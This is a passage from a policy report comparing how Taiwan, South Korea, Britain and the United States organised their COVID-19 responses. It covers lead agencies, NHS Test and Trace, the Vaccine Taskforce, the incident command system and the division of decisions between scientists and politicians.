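The outbreak also brought complaints about accountability. At a forum of the National Policy Foundation, a think tank of the opposition Kuomintang, the former legislator Arthur Chen said the legislature had almost no control over the NT$840 billion relief fund and only one of its committees could oversee the command center. He wanted a proper legal basis for measures that had begun as emergency ones, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The underlying problem is real, because the Act sets no end date for a command center and the regulation issued under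 it leaves the commander to propose dissolving the center. The cabinet closed the COVID-19 command center on 1 May 2023, its 1,197th day, by which time a deputy minister was in charge, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

South Korea's headquarters also lasted, through much worse waves. The country had 1,371 deaths by 26 January 2021, according to KDCA's *코로나바이러스감염증-19 국내 발생 현황* (2021), and 20,034 by 13 April 2022, according to the Central Disease Control Headquarters' *코로나19 국내 발생 및 예방접종 현황* (2022). The disease agency and the health ministry were still issuing the daily report together in April 2022. A stable lead did not prevent the later deaths. Most of them came with the Omicron variant, which infected so many people that thousands died despite its low fatality rate.

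Later criticism has focused more on the South Korean government's decisions than on who was in charge. In February 2026, the government accepted state auditors' findings on the response from 2021 to 2024 and promised clearer standards for distancing and isolation based on "scientific evidence", according to Asia Economy's *Accepting Board of Audit and Inspection’s COVID-19 Findings*. Shin and Ki describe long disputes over the rights of people in quarantine and over compensation for small businesses and vaccine injuries. The National Assembly did not pass a special compensation law for vaccine injuries until 2025.

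### Other explanations for the early results

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could screen nearly everyone who arrived. Both also have unitary governments, so neither had to negotiate closures with the equivalent of American states. These advantages helped but were not enough on their own. Britain is also an island, and its government had full control of health policy in England.

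Comparing each country with its own past is more useful. Taiwan was an island in both 2003 and 2020, and South Korea was a unitary state in both 2015 and 2020, so geography and constitution can't explain why they did better the second time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because SARS and MERS spread largely in hospitals, while COVID-19 spread widely in the community. 박 (2015) also points out in *Central government reform to improve national disease control* that South Korea controlled SARS well in 2003 with fewer staff and less money than it had for MERS, so more preparation doesn't always lead to better results.

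Recent experience with outbreaks probably mattered a great deal, and it affected the public as well as the government. *The Evolution of Vigilance* attributes South Koreans' willingness to follow health advice to their painful memory of MERS, and notes that many already wore masks against dust and pollution. The effect of such memories is hard to separate from the effect of the reforms, because the same outbreaks led to both.

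The surveillance powers are a strong rival explanation. After MERS, South Korea rebuilt its system for tracing contacts, and *The Korean 3T Practice* treats this as groundwork for the response to COVID-19. Officials could use location data to find contacts, and they published where patients had been. A country that copied the headquarters without these powers might get much less from it. Copying the powers too would mean a loss of privacy that many voters elsewhere would resist.

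Researchers who have looked at several causes together tend not to single out the lead agency. *Korea's Early COVID-19 Response* lists a new forum for quick decisions as one of several complementary measures, along with testing, supplies and the isolation of travellers. *Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19?* attributes the American results more to President Trump's leadership and poor coordination with the states. *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes* warns against treating the government as the hero and leaving out firms and civil society. *The Dynamics of Cross-Sector Collaboration in Centralized Disaster Governance*, a study of the MERS response, suggests that central control can limit how well organisations improvise together against a new threat.

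Low case numbers may also have helped the lead agencies stay in charge, rather than resulting from their leadership. A health minister can easily keep the lead while there are 49 cases, and Taiwan's structure might have looked very different in March 2020 with New York's numbers. But Taiwan's commander stayed in charge through the 2021 outbreak, and South Korea's headquarters lasted through Omicron, so the structures did not last only because case numbers were low. Their survival doesn't show whether they saved lives, though.

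Taiwan and South Korea show that a government can give a lead real powers before an emergency, and that senior politicians can then join the response without starting it over. They can't show how many deaths this prevented. People study these two countries because they did well, so a fair test would also need countries that had similar laws and did badly.

### What a planner could copy

Some of Taiwan's system would not transfer. The US Congress could not make governors follow a federal commander's instructions, and a British law giving one minister command over the others would sit awkwardly with a cabinet that decides collectively. Several features need neither, and the evidence for them is mostly that they address failures seen elsewhere:

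- **Duties for every ministry.** The plan lists what the education, transport and interior ministries must do, so that a health department does not have to persuade them during the outbreak.
- **A duty to answer requests.** As in South Korea, other departments supply staff and help unless they have a compelling reason to refuse. The US health department reported no refusals, so this probably matters less than having the staff ready.
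- **Named staff on a roster.** Each ministry knows whom it will send, and the lead sets the arrival time.
- **A leader for each alert level.** Officials should know who takes over at the next level before they reach it. Taiwan's practice also shows that a higher level can bring in more of the government without changing the person in charge.
- **Two ways to move the lead up.** The department can ask the head of government to take over, and the head of government can do so without being asked.
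- **A job for the lead that steps down.** Park went from leading the health ministry's effort to being first deputy with responsibility for disease control. The plan should settle this beforehand, which South Korea's law had not quite done.
- **Use in small emergencies.** Taiwan opened its center for a bird flu outbreak abroad in 2013, which gave officials practice at a low cost.
- **An end date and outside control.** Taiwan lacked an end date. A planner could have the lead's special powers lapse after, say, 90 days unless the legislature renews them, and require regular reports on spending.

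## Creating a new body during the emergency: three UK cases

Taiwan and South Korea responded to COVID-19 mostly with bodies they had built beforehand, while the British government created new ones during the pandemic. In April 2020 it set up the Vaccine Taskforce to secure vaccines, and in May it set up NHS Test and Trace to find infected people and their contacts in England. In August it announced that it would replace Public Health England (PHE), its public health agency, with what became the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). No 10 kept control of strategy throughout, so none of the three became the actual lead, but each took on a large part of the response, with very uneven results.

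### NHS Test and Trace

Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the Inquiry's latest findings, reports that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely. On 12 March the government stopped testing most people outside hospital. Public Health England (PHE) had good specialist laboratories and about 300 contact tracers, enough for a small outbreak. Ministers had never asked it to prepare for anything close to half a million tests a day.

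Hancock, the health secretary, promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of April, and DHSC opened large new "Lighthouse" laboratories with universities and companies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who had run a telecoms company, became executive chair of NHS Test and Trace on 7 May. The service opened three weeks later.

Despite its name, NHS Test and Trace belonged to DHSC, not the NHS, and DHSC's top official answered to Parliament for the programme's spending. But Harding reported to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary until December 2020, when she began reporting to Hancock. PHE's local teams still traced contacts in complicated outbreaks, such as those in care homes, while national call centres handled everyone else. Directors of public health, who work for councils and know their areas well, had little part in the original design.

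The Treasury allotted the service about £22 billion for its first year and £15 billion for its second. Together, these make up the "£37bn in total budget" that Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) gives for the programme. The government did not spend it all, though critics often quote the figure as if it had. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the service spent £13.5 billion in the first year, nearly £9 billion under budget. The Inquiry puts total spending at more than £25 billion. Most of the money paid for tests, and only a small part for tracing.

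By mid-June 2020 the service had contracts for 18,000 call handlers and 3,000 health professionals. At that point the call handlers were busy for about 1% of their paid time. In February 2021 the service was still using about 2,500 consultants, at an average daily rate of around £1,100.

Testing grew from a few thousand tests a day in March 2020 to a capacity of about 500,000 a day by the end of October. It failed badly in September, when schools reopened and demand far exceeded laboratory capacity. Some people had to travel a hundred miles or more for a test. The service returned 93% of in-person test results within 24 hours in June, but only 14% in mid-October.

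Tracing did less well. The government's scientific advisers wanted at least 80% of contacts reached, but by early November tracers had reached about two thirds. The reported rate then jumped, partly because the service stopped phoning each member of a household separately and counted them as reached once the infected person agreed to tell them. This was sensible, since the calls had annoyed families and added little, but it makes the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones.

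Reaching a contact was only useful if the person then stayed at home. In surveys available to the NAO, full compliance ranged from 10% to 59%. At the end of September, four months after tracing began, the government introduced a £500 payment for people on low incomes. According to LocalGov, the Inquiry found that people told to isolate felt let down and that targeted help came too late.

### What the auditors said, and the replies

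In its first report, in December 2020, the NAO credited the service with building capacity very quickly but criticised it for planning poorly for the September surge. The NAO also noted that the service had awarded most of its early contracts, by value, without competition. In its second report, in June 2021, the NAO found that tracing had improved but warned that the service could not show how much difference mass rapid testing was making. People had registered results for only about one in seven of the rapid tests the service had sent out.

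The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that works from the NAO's reports, was much harsher. In March 2021 it found no clear evidence that the service was effective overall. It also pointed out that ministers had justified the service's budget partly as a way to avoid another lockdown; England had had two more by then. In October 2021 the committee concluded that the service had not achieved its main aim of breaking chains of transmission and letting people return to normal life.

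Harding replied that more than 80% of the budget went on buying and carrying out tests, so it was wrong to treat the whole sum as the price of a failed call centre. Her defenders also argued that no testing system alone could hold back the second wave. Both points are fair, but the second is a better defence of the service than of the ministers who had said the service would hold back a second wave.

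The government also published a model-based estimate that testing, tracing and isolation had cut the reproduction number by 0.3 to 0.6 in October 2020. That would be a substantial effect, but the estimate included people who isolated because they felt ill, some of whom would have stayed at home without the service.

Better evidence came from an accident between 25 September and 2 October 2020, when PHE failed to pass 15,841 cases to the tracers promptly because it was loading laboratory results into an old spreadsheet format that ran out of rows. *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), by the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber, compares areas that had more of the missed cases with areas that had fewer. It estimates that prompt tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections over the next six weeks, relative to the cases the tracers had missed.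 The figure seems high for a service that reached only two thirds of contacts, and local testing and behaviour may have differed in unobserved ways. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that the tracing was useless.

The Inquiry's report on testing and tracing, published in November 2026, gives more support to the critics. It found the UK "simply not prepared" to test and trace at the scale needed. The four governments did not know what testing capacity they already had and failed to work with laboratories and councils that had relevant expertise, as LocalGov reported. But NHS Test and Trace can't be blamed for the worst period the report describes, the first three months in which the virus spread almost unchecked, because most of that period came before the service existed.

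### Tracing beside the councils

A fairer complaint is that the service built a national tracing system alongside a local one and was slow to connect them. PHE's local teams reached nearly all the contacts they pursued, while the national call centres reached about 60%. That comparison overstates the local teams' advantage, because one call to a care home's manager could cover dozens of contacts. The results after councils began following up people the call centres could not reach are a better test.

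Some councils started doing this in the summer of 2020, and in August the service cut about 6,000 national tracers and assigned others to work with local teams. Smith (2026) writes in *Public health is a trusted partner* that local tracers used doorstep visits and trusted relationships to reach people the national system had missed. She leads the Liberal Democrats in the councils' national association, so she has an interest in crediting councils, but the Inquiry also found that the government had under-used their expertise.

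Data were also a problem. When Leicester became the first city to face a local lockdown, at the end of June, its mayor complained that the government had only just given the council detailed figures on its own cases. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, De Souza (2026) says that directors of public health still want routine access to data down to postcode level, and local roles that the plan defines "from the outset".

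Councils could not have run the whole service, because they had no way to build laboratories for half a million tests a day and most had only a handful of people trained in tracing. A national body for laboratories, test supplies and software, with money for councils to hire tracers, would probably have worked better than one organisation doing everything.

The Inquiry now recommends a single system for the whole UK. The directors of public health welcome it, provided councils help develop it. A group of bereaved Welsh families is more wary. McNicholls Vale (2026) reports in *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”* that the group takes the recommendation to mean the UK government would do all testing and tracing, with "a huge significance for devolved countries". A shared system for laboratories and data would be easier to defend than a shared call centre, because Wales ran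 its tracing through local councils and health boards in 2020.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* puts the usual time for discovering, developing and approving a new vaccine at 10 to 20 years. In spring 2020 no department was responsible for investing in vaccines that might never work. PHE bought established vaccines for the routine programme, which requires different skills. Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, pressed for a dedicated team, and ministers announced one on 17 April.

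The taskforce was "a temporary unit" inside the business department, in the words of a UK Government submission to the Inquiry. The department already dealt with drug companies and paid for much of the country's research. In May Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new medicines, to chair the taskforce. She did the job unpaid for about six months and reported directly to him. The taskforce grew to roughly 200 people, including civil servants, industry specialists, and procurement staff from the Ministry of Defence.

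Its main task was to get a working vaccine for the British population as soon as possible. It also had to help supply other countries and strengthen British vaccine manufacturing. A panel of ministers that included the Treasury approved its large purchases, so Bingham did not have to take each deal through several departments in turn.

Since most experimental vaccines fail, the taskforce bought several kinds. By December 2020 it had arranged access to 357 million doses of seven vaccines:

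| Developer | Doses arranged by December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | 100 million |
| Novavax | 60 million |
| Valneva | 60 million |
| GSK/Sanofi | 60 million |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 40 million |
| Janssen | 30 million |
| Moderna | 7 million |

The regulator authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and the NHS gave the first dose outside a trial six days later, less than eight months after the taskforce began. The four nations gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. The government estimated that vaccination had prevented more than 112,000 deaths by late August that year.

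The NAO reported in December 2020 that buying, making and deploying the vaccines could cost up to £11.7 billion. In 2022 it found that the programme had secured early access to new vaccines and delivered them at unprecedented speed. The Hallett statement also describes the vaccines as one of the pandemic's successes.

It is less certain how much credit the taskforce deserves. Oxford and BioNTech had begun designing their vaccines in January, before the taskforce existed. European Union countries bought many of the same products and started vaccinating on 27 December, only 19 days after Britain. Britain then pulled well ahead and had given half its adults a first dose by 20 March 2021. Part of that lead came from delaying second doses to 12 weeks, a decision the taskforce did not make. The taskforce contributed early contracts, money for manufacturing, and a range of vaccine purchases that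 would have mattered far more if the first vaccines had failed.

The taskforce could also leave much of the work to others. Companies developed and made the vaccines, PHE stored and distributed them, and the NHS gave them to people. NHS Test and Trace had to create the whole service that people used, from the booking website to the call about isolation, which makes its job harder to compare with the taskforce's.

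Bingham left the taskforce at the end of 2020, as planned. In October 2022 the government split the taskforce's work, giving vaccine supply to UKHSA and relations with industry to the Office for Life Sciences. By then ministers had cancelled the Valneva contract and sold a new vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire before it opened. Bingham and her successor, Clive Dix, complained that the government was losing the expertise it had gathered. The government also broke up the business department in 2023 and, in 2026, abolished the technology department, which had inherited the business department's science work.

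### Replacing Public Health England

On 18 August 2020 Hancock announced that PHE would merge with NHS Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new unit that analysed outbreak data. Many of PHE's roughly 5,500 staff had read the news in a Sunday paper two days before. Harding became interim head of the merged body while still running NHS Test and Trace. The High Court later ruled that Hancock had not properly considered his legal duties on equality when he appointed her without an open competition.

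He argued that the country needed one body devoted to infectious disease and other outside threats, with both the scientific skill and the scale to respond. PHE also worked on obesity, smoking and other causes of poor health, and had never had that scale. He pointed to South Korea's disease agency and Germany's Robert Koch Institute as models. He wanted to make the change at once because, he said, a new influenza could arrive before COVID-19 was over.

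Opponents mostly objected to the timing and to the blame it implied. Richard Murray, who ran the King's Fund, a health research charity, said PHE appeared "to have been found guilty without a trial". PHE was an executive agency of DHSC, so Hancock could already give it instructions, and his department had controlled its budget. Managers would have to spend the winter working out who kept which job. Public health groups worried particularly about the work on smoking and obesity, because Hancock had not announced who would take it over.

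South Korea reformed its disease agency that September by enlarging it. The British government instead told PHE's staff that their employer would close, and could not tell many of them where they would work next.

The new body formally began in April 2021 as UKHSA, under Jenny Harries, previously England's deputy chief medical officer. It did not take over all its functions until 1 October, more than 13 months after the announcement. During those months, the country went through its deadliest winter of the pandemic and most of its first vaccination campaign. UKHSA was fully running when the Omicron variant arrived in late November, and it managed record levels of testing, largely using what PHE and NHS Test and Trace had built.

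The cost of the merger is hard to separate from the cost of mass testing, which went through the same accounts. The head of the NAO declined to give an opinion on UKHSA's first accounts, for 2021–22, because the agency could not produce enough evidence for large sums in them. He also criticised its governance. UKHSA was always likely to struggle with these accounts because it was new and had combined three organisations' books halfway through a financial year, including billions of pounds of testing contracts.

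A specialist agency may well be a good idea, because a body responsible only for health threats is easier to hold to account than one that also runs campaigns about sugar consumption. But that was not a reason to announce one in August 2020. Hancock could have given PHE more laboratory staff and clearer instructions that autumn, and merged the organisations once the vaccination campaign had eased.

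### When a new body is worth its start-up cost

| | NHS Test and Trace | Vaccine Taskforce | UKHSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of task | Broad: testing, tracing, local outbreaks and a return to normal life | Narrow: secure vaccines, with two secondary aims | Very broad: all infectious disease and other health threats |
| Authority | Reported to the prime minister at first, within DHSC's budget | Reported to the prime minister; a panel of ministers approved spending | Answered to the health secretary |
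| Existing capacity | Used PHE's teams, but under-used councils and existing laboratories | Relied on companies, PHE and the NHS | Absorbed PHE and NHS Test and Trace |
| Time to first result | Three weeks to opening; about six months to a capacity of 500,000 tests a day | Under eight months to the first vaccination | More than 13 months to full operation |

Harding and Bingham both had direct access to the prime minister, and ministers had appointed both from outside the civil service without open competition, so these factors don't explain the difference between the first two cases. Speed doesn't explain it either, since NHS Test and Trace opened within three weeks and the taskforce took months to show results.

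The clearest contrast between the cases is how much each body duplicated work that others were already doing. Bingham's team filled a gap. Harding's filled one in mass testing, where it did fairly well, but duplicated other people's work in tracing, where it did worse. Three cases from one country can't establish a rule, and vaccines also had the advantage of working even if the public did little more than turn up. Planners can still take some practical tests from these cases.

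Before creating a new body, a government should find out whether an existing one could do the job with more money and a clear instruction. If an existing body could do part of the job, the new one should do only the rest. Judging this requires a list of existing laboratories, staff and suppliers. Britain had no such list in 2020, and keeping one up to date costs little.

The new body's task should also be specific enough that an outsider could tell in six months whether it had succeeded, as with "secure enough doses of an effective vaccine". A body told to "enable people to return to a more normal life" can't be judged that way, because the outcome depends on too many other decisions, and the body will probably be blamed for all of them.

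A new body is worth creating in mid-crisis if it can deliver something useful well before the emergency is likely to end, even after its staff spend months on recruitment, contracts and office politics. A body to buy vaccines easily met this test in April 2020, because everyone expected to need vaccines for years. Merging agencies takes people away from the response immediately, while the benefits come later, so it should wait for a quieter period unless the existing agency has stopped functioning.

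Governments can set up a new body faster if they prepare the administrative details beforehand. A plan could contain a standard charter for a temporary taskforce that sets out who its chair reports to, which official is accountable for its spending, how ministers approve large contracts within a day or two, and how other bodies get its data. The plan could also list people from outside government who have agreed to serve and have already declared their interests. The charter should also name the department that will take over the work and include a budget for keeping the specialists, because the Vaccine Taskforce's skills were easier to assemble during the emergency than to keep afterwards.

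## Keeping a command structure working for years

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce lost much of its expertise after the emergency eased, but a lead body can also wear out during an emergency. COVID-19 kept American emergency staff at work for more than two years, most of them within a structure that firefighters had devised for fires lasting days or weeks.

### The incident command system

In 1970 a series of wildfires in southern California killed 16 people in about two weeks. Crews from different agencies had struggled to work together because they used different radio channels, job titles and chains of command. Fire services there then used a federally funded programme called FIRESCOPE to develop the incident command system (ICS), a standard way to organise everyone working on an incident. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) describes how ICS spread from severe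 wildfires to routine ones, and then to the fire service's other work. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, emergency organisations at every level of American government had to use it, as Jensen and Waugh note in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System* (2014).

ICS has five functions, which are the same for any incident:

| Function | At a wildfire | In a health department during an outbreak |
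|---|---|---|
| Command | Sets objectives and approves the plan | The same |
| Operations | Directs crews, bulldozers and aircraft | Runs testing, contact tracing and vaccination |
| Planning | Maps the fire, forecasts its spread and writes the plan | Tracks cases, forecasts demand and writes the plan |
| Logistics | Finds food, fuel and radios | Finds swabs, masks and refrigerators |
| Finance and administration | Records hours, contracts and claims | Records overtime, grants and purchases |

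At a small fire one officer may do all five jobs. As the fire grows, the incident commander appoints a chief for each function, and the chiefs appoint people below them. Everyone has one boss, and each supervisor manages three to seven people, ideally about five, a limit called the span of control. An operations chief with ten crews would split them into two groups of five and deal only with each group's supervisor.

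If several agencies have legal authority over the same incident, they can use unified command. Each agency sends a commander, and the commanders agree on one set of objectives and sign one plan. A single operations chief carries it out. No agency gives up its authority, but the arrangement works only if the commanders can agree. The Unified Coordination Group that FEMA and HHS formed in March 2020 applied the same idea to the federal response.

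### One operational period

Staff write a new incident action plan for each operational period, which often lasts 12 or 24 hours. Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town, and the state forestry chief, the county fire chief and the sheriff share command. The next period runs from 6 a.m. on Tuesday to 6 a.m. on Wednesday.

1. At noon on Monday the three commanders agree on two objectives: keep the fire north of the highway, and evacuate the eastern half of the town by noon on Tuesday.
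2. At 3 p.m. the operations chief asks for eight crews and two bulldozers to clear a firebreak. Logistics can get only one bulldozer by morning, so the chief assigns two of the crews to clear part of it by hand.
3. By 8 p.m. the planning section has written down each crew's task, supervisor and radio channel, along with the weather forecast and the route to the nearest hospital. The commanders sign the plan.
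4. At 5.30 a.m. on Tuesday the planning section briefs the supervisors, and the crews start half an hour later.
5. At noon on Tuesday the commanders review progress and set objectives for Wednesday.

By Tuesday morning, the information behind the plan is most of a day old. Charles Bailey, an emergency services chief, has criticised ICS for this, arguing that planners work from a snapshot and can't allow for what changes while they write. In *Learning From a 10-Year-Old Report*, Tim Riecker, an emergency management consultant who supports ICS, concedes that Bailey "isn't wrong" about how instructors teach the process. A day's delay usually matters less in a pandemic than at a fire. The bigger problem is that staff who write the next day's plan every day may have no time to plan for the autumn.

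### Why a pandemic is a poor fit

A pandemic has no single site with an edge that someone can draw on a map, as a wildfire does. Every county and hospital has its own incident and often its own commander, and none of these commanders is in charge of the whole. Wildfire crews go home when the fire is out, but a pandemic has no clear end, so nobody can tell the staff how long they will be needed.

Command also can't settle disputes over policy. Commanders at a fire all want it out and argue mainly about how to do it, but in a pandemic people disagree about the objective itself, such as whether to keep schools open if that means more infections. That choice belongs to elected politicians, and an incident commander who tries to make it will soon be overruled. In April 2021 Senator Chris Murphy complained that FEMA, the White House or HHS had "appeared to be calling the shots" depending on the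 day (Federal News Network, 2021). The Unified Coordination Group could ration ventilators, but it could not make the White House and the governors agree on when to reopen.

Most people on a hospital's or health department's command team also have an ordinary job. *Conceptual Framework for Understanding Incident Management Systems During Public Health Emergencies* (Clark-Ginsberg, Fisher and colleagues, 2022) notes that pressure to return to that job grows as the weeks pass. For *‘A system that is struggling’*, researchers interviewed 20 local health protection staff in England between June 2021 and March 2022. They said that they had too little capacity for the extra work and that their usual services had been disrupted. Public Health England's teams passed some of their COVID-19 tasks to other staff, mostly council employees, which moved part of the shortage elsewhere.

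Disaster sociologists had warned about some of this long before COVID-19. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. They found that ICS worked best when its users already belonged to one community, when the work was routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working emerged during the response. Fire services often meet those conditions, but a loose network of hospitals, councils, charities and laboratories facing a new virus meets hardly any of them. They called ICS a "partial solution" and doubted that the federal government could make it the basis for managing every disaster.

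Defenders of ICS have two replies. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* blames later revisions of the system, which let functions such as long-range planning decline. Riecker (2026), in *Attendance is not Readiness*, argues that people expect too much of ICS, because "People solve problems" and a structure doesn't. Both points are reasonable, but they concede a good deal to the critics. If long-range planning had declined, the version of ICS most agencies had learned by 2020 was weak in the function a pandemic needs most. Restoring that function still wouldn't make a network of people who don't know each other work together like a fire service.

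### The strain on FEMA

FEMA runs its part of a large disaster response from the National Response Coordination Center in Washington, where staff from several agencies work together. FEMA activated the center's response cell on 5 March 2020, two weeks before taking over operations from HHS. The center was still active 301 days later, when FEMA assessed its own work, and in February 2022, when Lee and colleagues called this the longest activation in the agency's history. In 2020, the center spent 168 days at Level 1, the highest level. The previous record was 76 days, set in 2017 during three major hurricanes and a series of wildfires.

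FEMA already had 43 open disasters and more than 5,000 people deployed before the COVID-19 response began. The pandemic added 57 simultaneous disaster declarations, and the usual hurricanes and fires followed.

The center had about 680 people on its rosters at any one time, many of whom served there in addition to another job at FEMA. Many could not work 12-hour shifts in person because of the virus. Managers were reluctant to release people for an unknown length of time, so FEMA struggled to keep to its usual 30-day deployments. The office that looked for replacements had no authority to manage the roster. Two of the center's sections reported high turnover, partly from burnout. In a June survey, 20% of respondents said the work was not shared evenly enough to prevent burnout.

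Between March and May FEMA gave 214 employees extra training and added 153 of them to the rosters. It also ended the night shift, let more people work remotely, borrowed specialists from other agencies and set up a small team to manage staffing. But FEMA could not use a short course to turn staff into experts in buying medical supplies, analysing data or using the Defense Production Act, and waiting for other agencies' experts slowed the work.

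The pressure on FEMA's staff continued into the second year. In April 2021, only one of the agency's 52 federal coordinating officers, who manage its work on individual disasters, was available for a new disaster, according to Federal News Network. A planner who chooses a lead for the size of its field staff should also ask how many of those people would still be available after a year that included a hurricane season.

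### What the evaluations found

There is little evidence on whether ICS improves the response to a long health emergency. Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, from the RAND Corporation and the CDC, reviewed 254 articles, consulted 50 experts and concluded that the effectiveness of ICS in public health was unclear, partly because few people agreed on what to measure. They proposed 23 items to measure, including staff fatigue and closing the structure down on time, but did not test whether doing well on them leads to better results.

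*The epidemiology and surveillance response to pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* describes how 12 local health departments in the San Francisco Bay Area responded in 2009. All 12 used ICS, but only one strictly followed its structure and reporting rules. Most followed them on and off, often returning to their ordinary arrangements. Two activated ICS in separate phases, first to understand the outbreak and later to distribute the vaccine. This looks more like a sensible response to an emergency with a quiet period in the middle than a lack of discipline.

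*Implementation of the Hospital Incident Command System* (2024) reviews 12 American articles on COVID-19. Eight reported that the system improved communication, and eight described changes hospitals made to its structure. The literature is largely case reports on single institutions, so these figures can't show how often the system failed or whether another structure would have worked as well.

The one study with a comparison group is *Iranian primary healthcare system's response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. In June 2020, trained assessors scored 60 district health networks on how well they managed the pandemic. The average was about 79 out of 100, and the 41 networks with an active incident command system scored significantly higher than the rest. But the scores covered command, planning and logistics, which are parts of an incident command system, so a network that used one was likely to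 score well whether or not its patients benefited. Better-run networks may also have been more likely to activate one.

*Participatory Monitoring and Evaluation of the COVID-19 Response* covers Douglas County, Kansas, where local partners logged 642 response activities between February and November 2020. Activity rose sharply after they set up incident command, but the county also found its first case in the third week of March, so the virus may explain the increase as well as the command structure does.

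Together, these studies suggest that ICS helps organisations get started and share information. They are much less informative about the second year because most of the data come from 2020. The best evidence on how well the structure works over time is the testimony of people who ran it.

ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Incident Command and Scalability in a Pandemic*, from the US health department's information service for emergency planners, reports interviews with six hospital emergency leaders after the first wave. Two of them, from Mount Sinai in New York, called the work "chronic emergency management" and found it very hard to sustain. Craig DeAtley's team at MedStar Washington Hospital Center found that its command centre did not need to stay open all night, so it cut the centre's hours to 12 to 14 a day. The team also replaced its daily action plan with a weekly one. At Northwell Health in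 New York, two senior clinical leaders who had been in the command room fell ill with COVID-19 on 12 March. Northwell's chief quality officer, Mark Jarrett, concluded that everyone needed "at least one, if not two, layers of backup".

Stamford Hospital in Connecticut activated incident command on 9 March 2020, two days before admitting its first COVID-19 patient. By 14 April, the 305-bed hospital had 151 COVID-19 patients. Hartnett, Houston and Rose (2022), in *Augmentation of a Hospital Incident Command System to Support Continued Waves*, write that the system was "not designed to withstand prolonged crisis circumstances". The hospital therefore wrote a playbook for later waves, with triggers and a fixed order for opening extra intensive care units while normal services continued. The paper comes from hospital staff and doesn't compare results before and after the playbook, so the playbook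 is a useful but unproven model.

### Acute and enduring phases

In the acute phase of an emergency, leaders must make decisions within hours or days, and staff drop their ordinary work to help. In the enduring phase, the emergency continues, but much of the work has become repetitive and ordinary services have to resume alongside it. This phase is less frantic but can be harder to staff. One hospital described in *Operating in recurrent crises* had less demand for other care at the start of the pandemic, which freed staff to treat COVID-19 patients. Later it had to treat COVID-19 patients and its other patients at the same time.

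People in the middle of a response may not notice when its acute phase ends. DeAtley's team was months into the pandemic when it realised that it had "come to the end of an acute response". A plan can't give the date in advance, but it can require someone to check every few weeks whether the acute phase is over, and prepare four things for when it is.

The rota comes first because round-the-clock cover needs so many people. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 168 hours a week, or four people working 42 hours each. A command team with ten such posts needs 40 people, or 50 if a fifth of them are ill or on leave at any time. Running the same posts for 12 hours a day cuts the total to 25, with the same allowance for absence. A night shift therefore doubles the staff needed, and the lead should keep one only while decisions can't wait until morning. The rota should also give each person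 an end date, because FEMA's managers were slow to release staff they might not get back.

Every senior post needs a deputy who can take over the same day. Northwell had deputies sit in on calls, so they already knew the work when they had to step in. At least one deputy should work from another building during an epidemic, and the plan should list the decisions a deputy may make alone.

The head of government's office should also schedule reviews of the lead agency, perhaps 60 days after the response begins and every three months after that. Somebody outside the agency should do the reviews, since an agency may overstate how well it is coping, as Britain's health department did. The reviewer would check whether the lead still has enough staff and whether the main task has changed, say from buying masks to giving vaccinations. The same agency should keep the lead unless the reviewer finds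 a strong reason to change it, because each change causes weeks of confusion.

The last step is to move the work from emergency command to a standing programme. Each task gets a permanent owner, a budget and staff whose main job is that task. At Stamford, for example, the human resources department split into a COVID-19 team and a day-to-day team. British central government takes the equivalent step when it moves work from COBR to a taskforce.

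The American task forces became working groups in June 2020 partly for this reason, but within weeks cases surged and many states reversed their reopenings. A standing programme therefore needs a way to return to emergency command, with a trigger that staff can recognise and a list of the people who will return. At Stamford, a separate centre for hiring and placing clinical staff reopens as soon as the hospital's units reach critical numbers.

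## Dividing decisions between technical experts and politicians

Under incident command, elected politicians still make the largest policy choices. In a pandemic they rely on scientists to estimate the likely effects of each choice, so a plan has to specify where the scientists' job ends. In 2020 the American, British, Swedish and French governments each set that limit differently.

### Who should decide

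The main argument for letting experts decide is that politicians may delay. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, and a politician who hopes for better figures next week is likely to wait. Some leaders also struggle with the arithmetic. Hallett reports that Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, noted in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", though Vallance did not think the prime minister was unusual in this.

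Few people who worked on the pandemic argued outright for rule by experts. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan makes a general case for giving more political power to people who know more. Northern Ireland's ministers came fairly close to rule by experts in practice. Arlene Foster, then first minister, told the Inquiry that following the science was at first "the principal and foremost consideration" and "something of a comfort blanket" for society.

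Britain's senior scientists mostly wanted elected leaders to decide. Vallance said that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but has no special knowledge of whether preventing them is worth a term of lost lessons. People who lose their income or liberty because of a decision should also be able to vote out whoever made it.

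Advice is harder to separate from decisions than this suggests. According to the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, advice becomes more useful as it gets closer to recommending something, but recommending something requires a judgement about values (summarised in Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2025, *Bespoke science*). She proposes that advisers publish their disagreements and that citizen juries hear rival groups of scientists.

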